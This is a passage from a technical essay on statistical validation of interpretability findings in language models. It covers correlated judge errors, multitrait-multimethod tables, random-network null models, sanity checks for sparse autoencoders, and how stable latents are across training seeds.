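Varying the prompt adds less independent evidence than varying the model. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, to check product labels for online shops. The correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Together, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones.

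*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that more accurate judges are not necessarily more independent when models judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were over 90% accurate, but their error correlation was 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4. Adding five of the weaker judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three frontier models alone had the most accurate majority vote, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed group, so a higher effective number does not guarantee a more accurate result.

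$r$ is the correlation between errors, so calculating it requires known answers. A high correlation between a latent's activity and a probe's score doesn't show that their errors are related, because two measurements with no errors would also agree. For most features the right answers aren't known, so a researcher has to estimate $r$ on other cases where they are.

The average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. The researcher should therefore check the correlation for each pair of measurements, especially pairs that share many entries in the table of shared items.

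The effective number doesn't replace the likelihood ratio either. In the earlier example with $s = 0.1$, the errors of any two measurements have a correlation of 0.47 when the boundary isn't real, so ten measurements count as 1.9 independent ones. The likelihood ratio for ten unanimous reports is 4.1, but raising the ratio for one measurement, 4.8, to the power of 1.9 gives about 20. The effective number describes how much the average error varies, whereas an artefact matters most when all the measurements agree.

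### Comparing agreement across two concepts

Both calculations need numbers that a researcher may not have. Another approach is to measure a neighbouring concept with the same methods and check whether the measurements distinguish the two concepts.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) developed this approach for psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A questionnaire score for honesty reflects both honesty and how people answer questionnaires. Two scores can therefore agree because they measure the same trait or because they come from the same method. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

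The table can show convergent validity, meaning that different methods agree about the same trait, and discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits don't agree too closely. Two methods measuring the same trait should correlate substantially. Their correlation should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods, and preferably higher than that between different traits measured by the same method. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method is used, which takes at least three traits to check.

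Here is a hypothetical table for the concepts "legal" and "formal", each measured by a latent and a probe on the court-heavy corpus.

| | Legal latent | Formal latent | Legal probe | Formal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal latent | – | | | |
| Formal latent | 0.80 | – | | |
| Legal probe | 0.70 | 0.70 | – | |
| Formal probe | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | – |

The legal latent has a correlation of 0.70 with the legal probe, but it correlates just as strongly with the formal probe and even more strongly with the formal latent. The table therefore shows that the methods agree, but it gives no evidence of a legal boundary distinct from a formal one. A researcher who compared only the legal latent with the legal probe would miss this and might call their correlation confirmation.

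These numbers would arise if none of the four measurements responded to law itself. Suppose 70% of the variance in each score comes from formality, 10% from a quirk of the method and 20% from noise. Any two scores then have a correlation of at least 0.70, and two from the same method have a correlation of 0.80.

Suppose the researcher instead uses texts in which law and formality overlap less. Half of each score's variance comes from what the two concepts have in common, 20% from the concept it is meant to measure, 10% from the method and 20% from noise. The legal latent and legal probe still have a correlation of 0.70, which is the one number most researchers would report. But the correlation between different concepts falls to 0.50 across methods and 0.60 within a method, so the measurements pass.

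Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings of each trait correlated at most 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. In an animal study, hunger and thirst measured with an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated measurements of either one. Campbell and Fiske also complained that researchers often published results for only one trait measured by two methods. Comparing a legal latent with a legal probe likewise covers only one concept measured by two methods.

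If two methods share a source of error, all the correlations between them rise, including the one that is supposed to show validity, so the differences between the correlations matter more than their size. On the court-heavy corpus, those differences may be too small to see. If half its passages are formal, nine-tenths of those are court opinions and no informal passage is about law, perfect detectors of law and formality would still correlate at about 0.90.

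Campbell and Fiske recommended including traits that should be unrelated and, where the methods can't be fully independent, varying the data sources. The researcher could calculate the table on equal numbers of court opinions, diplomatic letters, angry messages from tenants and casual messages about other things. Law and formality would then be unrelated in the texts, so any remaining correlation between the two concepts would have to come from the measurements. Passing this test would only separate law from formality. The latent might still respond to long sentences or to talk of disputes, and each such alternative explanation needs its own row in the table.

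Noise can also distort the comparison. If the probes are noisier than the latents, the probes' correlations with everything else fall, which can make the latents' method look more influential than it is. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) address this in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* by measuring each combination of trait and method in several ways, estimating the correlations without the noise, and testing the differences statistically. A researcher could similarly train several probes for each concept on different passages, but this would correct only for random error, not for the effects of a shared corpus.

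Researchers have rarely filled in such a table for SAE features. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence for these features, has one with rows for two SAEs trained from different random starts, for probes and for an analysis of the network's weights. It gives a result only for the two SAEs, whose agreement was low to moderate for most features, and the cells that compare different methods are empty. Even if complete, the table would test only convergent validity, because it covers one concept at a time. Adding a second concept would show whether an SAE can distinguish a "deception" feature from a "formal language" feature that merely occurs alongside deception in the training data, which *Case Study* says is unknown.

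### When repeating a measurement works better

So far, using different sources and methods has looked better than repeating the same ones. The general form of this idea is what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that more varied evidence confirms a claim more strongly, other things being equal. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* that the thesis has exceptions.

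In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability $q$. A reliable instrument always reports the truth. An unreliable one ignores the truth and gives a positive report at random, with probability $u$. For two positive reports from separate instruments, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{q+(1-q)u}{(1-q)u}\right)^2$$

For two positive reports from the same instrument, which is either reliable both times or unreliable both times, it is

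$$\frac{q+(1-q)u^2}{(1-q)u^2}$$

If $q$ and $u$ are both 0.2, two instruments give a ratio of about 5.1 and one instrument used twice gives about 7.3. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports only 4% of the time, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works, which also makes the first report more credible. Repetition gives the higher ratio whenever $(1-u)(1-q)$ is greater than 0.5, which requires an instrument that is probably unreliable but rarely gives a positive report when it is. If $q$ rises to 0.8, two instruments give 441 and repetition gives 101.

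In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) objected that unreliable instruments in science seldom give random results. An economist who computes the same correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer, however misleading the data are. Claveau also discussed OPERA, an experiment that in 2011 seemed to find neutrinos travelling faster than light. Repeating it with an identical setup would have convinced few physicists, because a hidden fault would have produced the same result again. Another experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam.

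Claveau therefore changed the model so that an unreliable instrument is biased and always gives the same report. With $q$ and $u$ at 0.2, the ratio then stays at 2.25 however often the researcher repeats the measurement with the same instrument, but a positive report from a second instrument still raises it to 5.1.

Which model applies to a feature depends on the suspected error. If a latent might be an accident of its random start, retraining from a new start is like getting another report from a randomising instrument, because the same accident probably won't happen twice. If the latent might instead be an artefact of the corpus, retraining on that corpus is like repeating OPERA, because both runs can share the same error.

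Claveau also considered instruments that are only partly independent. When an instrument has less than about an 18% chance of being reliable, more independence can weaken the evidence, though this depends on how one measures partial independence. Claveau and Grenier later found that exceptions can occur however reliable the sources are, and concluded that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

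The exceptions are less worrying in a more realistic model. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes (2021) let reliable instruments make random errors and let biased ones sometimes report against their bias. Whether repetition is better then depends only on which kind of instrument has the lower ratio of false positive rate to true positive rate. Repetition is better if the biased kind does.

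Suppose an unbiased medical study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. The ratio of its false positive rate to its detection rate is 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%. If a study biased by its sponsor always detects a real effect, repetition is better than a different kind of study only when the biased study's false positive rate is below 6.25%. (Their summary for general readers, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, gives 21% because it swaps the two error rates.) A biased study that accurate would be better than the unbiased one at telling real effects from nonexistent ones. Most biased studies are much less accurate, so a different kind of study is usually the better choice.

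The shared-artefact formula is a special case of this model. When the artefact is present, a measurement always shows the boundary, whether or not it is real, so the ratio of its false positive rate to its true positive rate is 1. Without the artefact, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A second source is therefore always better than a second measurement on the first source, if the two measurements are equally good and the sources' artefacts are unrelated.

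A measurement on a second corpus can add more evidence than another measurement on the original, even if it is much less accurate. When $s$ is 0.1, a positive result from a second good measurement on the original corpus multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 1.6, from 4.8 to 7.6. Suppose the only measurement available on a new corpus gives a positive result for 60% of real boundaries and 30% of unreal ones, and the new corpus has the same one-in-ten chance of an artefact. A positive result from that measurement multiplies the ratio by 1.7.

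## Measuring how much agreement random networks and random features produce

To estimate how often measurements would agree on a boundary that doesn't exist, a researcher can apply them to a null model, which is a network, feature set or labelling known to lack the structure in question. If the measurements also agree on the null model, their agreement about the real network is weak evidence that the boundary exists.

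### Running the pipeline on a null model

The researcher first has to choose what to randomise. Each option destroys some structure and keeps the rest, so each tests a different explanation of the result.

| Null model | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | The architecture, the texts and one fixed vector per token |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | What the layers learned to compute | The above, plus the similarities between words that the embeddings learned |
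| A new random vector each time a token occurs | Any link between a word and its vector | The trained weights of the layers |
| Shuffled labels | The link between the inputs and the concept | The trained network and its activations |
| Random feature directions | What the SAE or probe learned about where to look | The trained network and its activations |

Embeddings are the vectors a network looks up for each token before its first layer. Even in a fully random network, the word "plaintiff" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so a probe might identify court opinions by their vocabulary. Shuffled labels are a much easier null to beat, because no probe can predict them better than chance on new passages. A probe for "legal language" would therefore beat this null even if it had learned only formality.

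The researcher then runs the same pipeline on the null model, including the step of picking an interesting latent. Suppose the latents of a null SAE separate legal from other text with an average accuracy of 55% and a standard deviation of 4 points. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of 16,000 latents will reach about 71%. A researcher who picked the best latent of the real SAE and measured 70% should compare it with the null SAE's best latent, at 71%, rather than with the null average of 55%.

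Some measurements don't work on every null. A random network generates gibberish, so steering it towards legal text is meaningless. A better null for the steering test is to push the real network along a random direction of the same length and have the same model rate the output.

The result to report is the excess over the null, together with how often the null did as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false positives in the field, recommends a standard test for the second part. If $k$ out of $B$ null models score at least as high as the real network, then

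$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

Suppose a legal probe is 93% accurate on the real network, while 100 random networks average 90% and four of them reach 93%. The excess is 3 points and $p$ is 5/101, or about 0.05. The test is valid for any number of null models, but the smallest possible $p$ is 0.048 with 20 null models and 0.0099 with 100.

The same runs also estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that all the measurements agree when there is no real boundary. If three measurements all show the boundary in 10 of 100 random networks, that probability is about 0.1, and the ratio is at most about 10. If they never all show it in those 100 networks, the probability could still be as high as 0.03, so the runs don't justify assuming a ratio above about 33.

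These estimates include only artefacts that a random network can reproduce. If the trained network had learned formality but not law, the measurements would agree on the wrong label, "legal language", more strongly than they would in any random network.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

The largest test of this kind on SAEs used the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of each model. One was the trained model, and another was the same model before training. For two more, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix. One of these also had random embeddings, while the other kept the trained ones. The fifth was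 a control that kept the trained weights but used a new random vector for each token every time it occurred.

The SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens of web text, at layers spread through each model. Each SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension and allowed 32 to be active at once. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents drawn at random from each SAE. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used only the description to predict whether the marked tokens activated the latent.

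In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control in how well the SAEs reconstructed their activations. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results. In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained versions.

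The null models with rescaled random weights resembled the trained model somewhat more closely than the untrained model did, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A researcher who compares a trained network only with its untrained starting point may therefore be measuring an effect of weight size.

One measure did separate the trained model from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated it most and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activity that fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares measures how widely the activity is spread:

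$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "court" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones, because most of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

A latent with high entropy is a good candidate for a learned feature only if its description also predicts its activity. The control had the highest entropy of all, because its latents responded to noise and so were active on arbitrary tokens. Heap and colleagues call the entropy measure preliminary and note that it doesn't measure abstractness directly.

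### Why random networks score well

One explanation is that a random network passes on real structure from its input. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums of features, $x = Dz$ plus a little noise, where $z$ lists how strongly each feature is present. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z + \text{noise}$$

The same features are present on the same inputs, and only their directions have changed. An SAE trained on the output can find these features and would describe the activations correctly, even though the features don't reflect anything the network learned to do.

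Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks with ReLU units. SAEs could describe the original data far more compactly when it was built from sparse features than when it was structureless noise. This difference was much smaller after the data had passed through the networks, because they had made the noise look sparse too. Random networks may therefore create apparent features as well as preserve real ones. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in the language models.

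Other interpretability researchers replied that the scoring was partly responsible. Latents that respond to a single word are the easiest to describe and score, and random networks mostly yield latents of this kind. Anthropic researchers had already seen this in 2023, when they also trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights for *Towards monosemanticity*. They found many single-token latents, along with others they couldn't make sense of. Automated scores did separate the random model from the trained one, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models.

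Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that language differs from chess because many of its meaningful concepts are rare, so a random network that preserves rare patterns will preserve those concepts too. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

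These replies explain the near-tie but don't remove it. When a latent in a random network responds to the word "span" and its description mentions that word, the high score is correct. But an accurate description doesn't show that the network learned the feature. Heap and colleagues have moved towards this narrower reading. They first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to one about the metrics. For a latent labelled "legal language", the entropy is a quick first check. If nearly all of the latent's activity falls on "plaintiff", a random network would probably have produced it too.

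### Freezing part of the autoencoder at random

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests three designs of this kind. The first freezes the encoder, which determines when latents are active, at random values and trains the rest as usual. The second does the same with the decoder, which holds the latents' directions. The third lets the decoder directions move during training but keeps the cosine between each direction and its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

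The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 500 million tokens and 73,728 latents. These are the results for one common type of SAE with about 160 latents active at a time.

| SAE | Share of variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
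| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. No single restricted SAE comes close to the fully trained ones on all three measures, and the frozen decoder does badly at editing.

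Across three layers and two language models, fully trained SAEs also did significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the scores are equal. The interpretability scores came from a single run with 200 latents per SAE.

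The near-tie in probing occurs because probing, like automated interpretability, depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent received another latent's direction. The score for interpretability stayed at 0.79 and the score for probing with five latents stayed at 0.86, but the score for causal editing fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

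Freezing the encoder is therefore the fairer test for those two measures, and it lowered both. The probing score fell from 0.72 to 0.64, and only about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Random activation patterns still produced some well-described latents. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. This is another reason to include the selection step in the null.

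The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds, because training can partly align its latents with features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any given feature's direction has practically no chance of falling within the allowed range of one of the random starting points. But a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly. If a latent starts in direction $w$ and a feature's direction $y$ is at right angles to it, training can move the latent to $0.8w + 0.6y$. This stays within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, far more than two unrelated directions would have.

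Their results with tighter limits suggest that this freedom matters. As the minimum cosine rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95, the largest possible overlap with such a feature falls from 0.6 to 0.44 to 0.31, and the editing score falls from 0.73 to 0.71 to 0.68. Comparable directions that couldn't move at all scored 0.56. So the editing score depends on what the decoder learns, though a small amount of learning produces most of the improvement.

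They chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary SAE train. A tenth of the way through training, it explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but the cosines between its directions and their random starting points were still concentrated near 0.8. If Gemma Scope's SAEs stayed equally close to their shared starting directions, latents with the same index at different layers would have a cosine of 0.64 for that reason alone. However, the SAEs may have moved further by the end of training.

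### What a near-tie implies about a metric

A near-tie can also arise because a metric has little room to vary. The causal editing test might, for example, replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the network now places Paris in Japan while still stating that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the country and at preserving the language, so an edit that does nothing could score about 0.5.

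On a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder collapsed. It explained none of the variance, and the probes performed at chance. It still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The small gaps between the two kinds of SAE at that layer are therefore poor evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and a random decoder, setting the threshold so that about as many latents were active as in the original. It scored below the original on all six benchmarks in a widely used suite. Interpretability fell from 0.79 to 0.69, probing from 0.86 to 0.74 and editing from 0.70 to 0.29. The standard metrics can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one, at least on the one Gemma layer tested.

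A random SAE's probing accuracy of 0.74 is well above the 0.5 that guessing would give. It achieves about two thirds of the original SAE's advantage over guessing, and Chanin warns that a reader could mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE. An accuracy of 0.75 might look respectable in a paper that didn't report this null, so the excess over a null is more informative than the raw score.

A metric can pass this test and still be a poor guide to quality. One of the six benchmarks deletes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks that probes for other professions are affected less. The random SAE correctly scored almost zero on it. But when Chanin tested several SAEs during training, deleting 500 latents at a time, their scores fell as training continued.

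When a trained SAE and a null score almost the same, a high score is very weak evidence that training produced a given latent. Suppose 70% of the latents in the trained SAE have an interpretability score above 0.85, and so do 60% of those in the null. A score above 0.85 then multiplies the odds that a latent reflects something learned by a likelihood ratio of only 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2. The latent might still be real, and its description might be accurate.

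The scores also don't establish how good the features are. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, although a separate test on artificial data with known features found that an SAE can reconstruct its input well but recover the features poorly. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new type of SAE, on the same data and with several seeds, and examining the gap for each metric separately. Because that protocol compares whole SAEs, someone defending one latent needs to compare it with the best latents from the restricted versions, chosen in the same way.

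### Testing probes against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which identified places in the fish's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar false positives for several interpretability methods, and applies its significance test to probes. In one experiment, linear probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. The probes did far better than guessing on every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Words like "terrible" may be enough for the task, and a random network's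 activations preserve information about them.

Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers. The other layers may still hold this information, because much of it is already available from the tokens and survives random layers. The comparison with random networks measures only what training added. Raw accuracy is the relevant number for finding out whether a network holds the information at all.

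A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models had random layers but kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. The difference was modest but about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks. Because a small excess can be highly significant, researchers should report its size as well as its significance.

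### Why beating a random network does not settle the explanation

A routine statistical correction would have eliminated the salmon's apparently active brain regions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that much of interpretability has a harder problem and distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail.

Estimation error is the most familiar failure. The result changes with the seed or the sample, or the researcher tested many latents without correcting for it. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as would happen if the network represented law in a way that no single direction captures. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The remaining failure is claiming something the researcher didn't measure, such as concluding that the network uses the concept "legal" because a probe can read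 it from the activations.

Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and null models catch many of the mismatches, but neither resolves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model used to answer questions about the network. To define the task, a researcher has to state which questions count, which explanations are allowed and how to measure errors. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences the researcher has decided to ignore.

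A small example in the paper shows how this can fail. A system copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, $A$ and $B$. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals $X$. To find out which units produce the output, a researcher tests each candidate explanation by setting the units outside it to 0.

Keeping only $A$, only $B$, or both units reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out "both", which is the correct description, and leaves $A$ and $B$ tied. Since the two units are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. Comparing the system with random ones doesn't help either, because all three explanations fit the real system perfectly and so get the same score and the same $p$.

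A different kind of question does help. If the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the output becomes 1. The explanation that mentions only $B$ predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only $A$ in the same way, leaving only the explanation that mentions both. Adding questions can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly.

In this example, the researcher knew which interventions would separate the candidates. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the right interventions is an open problem. In such cases, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that still fits, rather than only the one the method returned.

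On the court-heavy corpus, "law" and "formality" are much like $A$ and $B$, because both labels beat a random network by about the same margin. A thousand more random networks would make the $p$-value more precise but wouldn't favour either label, so the researcher can report only that the latent responds to one of them or to some mixture of the two.

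## Repeating the analysis on the same data with new seeds, dictionary sizes and models

Null models help to show whether training produced a latent. To check whether training would produce it again, researchers repeat the analysis on the same data with a different random seed, dictionary size or model. These reruns can expose boundaries that depend on the details of one training run.

### Matching the features of two runs

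The latents of an SAE come in no particular order, so latent 4,071 in one run is usually unrelated to latent 4,071 in the next, unless the runs had the same seed, as in Gemma Scope. Researchers therefore pair latents across runs by calculating the cosine similarity between each decoder direction in the first run and every decoder direction in the second.

The nearest-neighbour rule pairs each latent with the closest latent in the other run, even if several latents get the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, gives every latent a different partner and maximizes the sum of the cosines. Suppose latents A and B in the first run have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with latent X in the second, and 0.2 and 0.3 with latent Y. The nearest-neighbour rule pairs both with X. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with X and B with Y, because those cosines sum to 1.2 rather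 than 1.0. This leaves B without a real counterpart, since its cosine with Y is only 0.3.

Such conflicts seem to be rare. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the two rules on SAEs for GPT-2 and found that both rules matched about 98% of the features that at least one matched. The criterion for a match makes more difference. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average of each latent's best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine is above 0.7, and the share that also pass when the encoder directions are compared.

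The usual cosine threshold is 0.7. A cosine that high would almost never occur by chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with a given latent. Paulo and Belrose also found that the cosines of matched latents form two clusters, one high and one low, so there is a natural place for a cut-off between them.

But a cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for a boundary, since it allows two matched directions to be about 46 degrees apart. Suppose a network represents law and formality along two directions at right angles. A latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The rule would count it as the same feature as a pure law latent in another run, and also as the same feature as a pure formality latent.

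A researcher can guard against this by also comparing the inputs that activate the matched latents. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did so for latents that reappeared in every run in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. The median correlation between a latent's activity and its partner's was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The matched latents therefore had much the same boundary on that text. On the court-heavy corpus, though, a law latent and a mixed latent would also be active on mostly the same passages, so this comparison might not distinguish them.

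Matched latents may also differ in their effects on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of these effects, alongside how many have high cosine similarity.

### What changes when only the seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for two SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

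When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in the first appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had a 42% chance of reappearing in each rerun, that figure would be only about 1%. Latents evidently differ greatly in how reproducible they are, so the average for a whole SAE is a poor guide to any one latent.

A latent with a good description may not reappear in another run. One latent in the first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its cosine with its assigned partner in the second SAE was only 0.10. Another, for abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, scored 0.85 and had a cosine of 0.44. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples for their contrast, and latents found in more runs had better scores on average. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide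 up the activations, rather than a complete and universal list of the features a network uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated a reappearance probability for each latent. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and chose one SAE as the anchor. The probability for each anchor latent was the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%.

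The unstable latents had little effect individually. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a set of stable latents and, separately, a set of unstable ones. The unstable set was four times as large, to allow for its latents being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

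Unstable latents mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones responded more often to constructions and broader meanings. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. GPT-5 could identify a latent's group from its description alone with 88% accuracy.

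Seed stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which automated scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents' descriptions could still score well. A latent that reappears reliably across seeds is therefore unlikely to be the kind of artefact a random network produces.

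Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear. Six simple statistics distinguished stable latents from unstable ones with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often the latent was active. Latents with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. These statistics can help to screen candidates before training more SAEs.

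### A reproducible region with different divisions

A latent can fail to reappear because the new SAE has no latents in that part of the activation space, or because it divides that part differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds as on the SAE it was trained on. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs.

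By one measure, the unstable latents spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two arbitrary regions that large would also overlap considerably, so the classifier's success is probably stronger evidence than the overlap.

An artificial example shows how SAEs can learn different latents for the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of reruns. Combining a few directions in a plane can give any other direction in it, so the SAEs had many ways to describe the same data. The researchers note that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real network arises this way.

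Reruns can reproduce the outer boundary of a region without reproducing the divisions inside it. Suppose one run has separate latents for contracts, statutes and court opinions, with their directions at right angles to each other, and another run has a single latent that points equally along all three. Its cosine with each is 0.58, so none of the four latents has a match under the 0.7 rule. Yet both runs may separate the same legal documents from everything else. The reruns would then support the claim that legal documents form a distinct region, but not the claim that statutes form a category of their own.

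Before dismissing a latent as an accident of its seed, a researcher should check whether a few latents in the other run can jointly reproduce its direction. The number must be small because 768 latents with linearly independent directions can reproduce any direction in a 768-dimensional space. A useful baseline is how well the same number of latents, selected in the same way, can reproduce a random direction.

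### Consistency as a standard

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error and sparsity. Reporting it matters most for SAEs that other people will reuse, because descriptions of the latents are hard to build on if the latents change with every run.

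They propose a measure called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. If the two runs have decoder directions $a_i$ and $a'_j$, with $n$ latents each, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|\cos(a_i, a'_j)\right|$$

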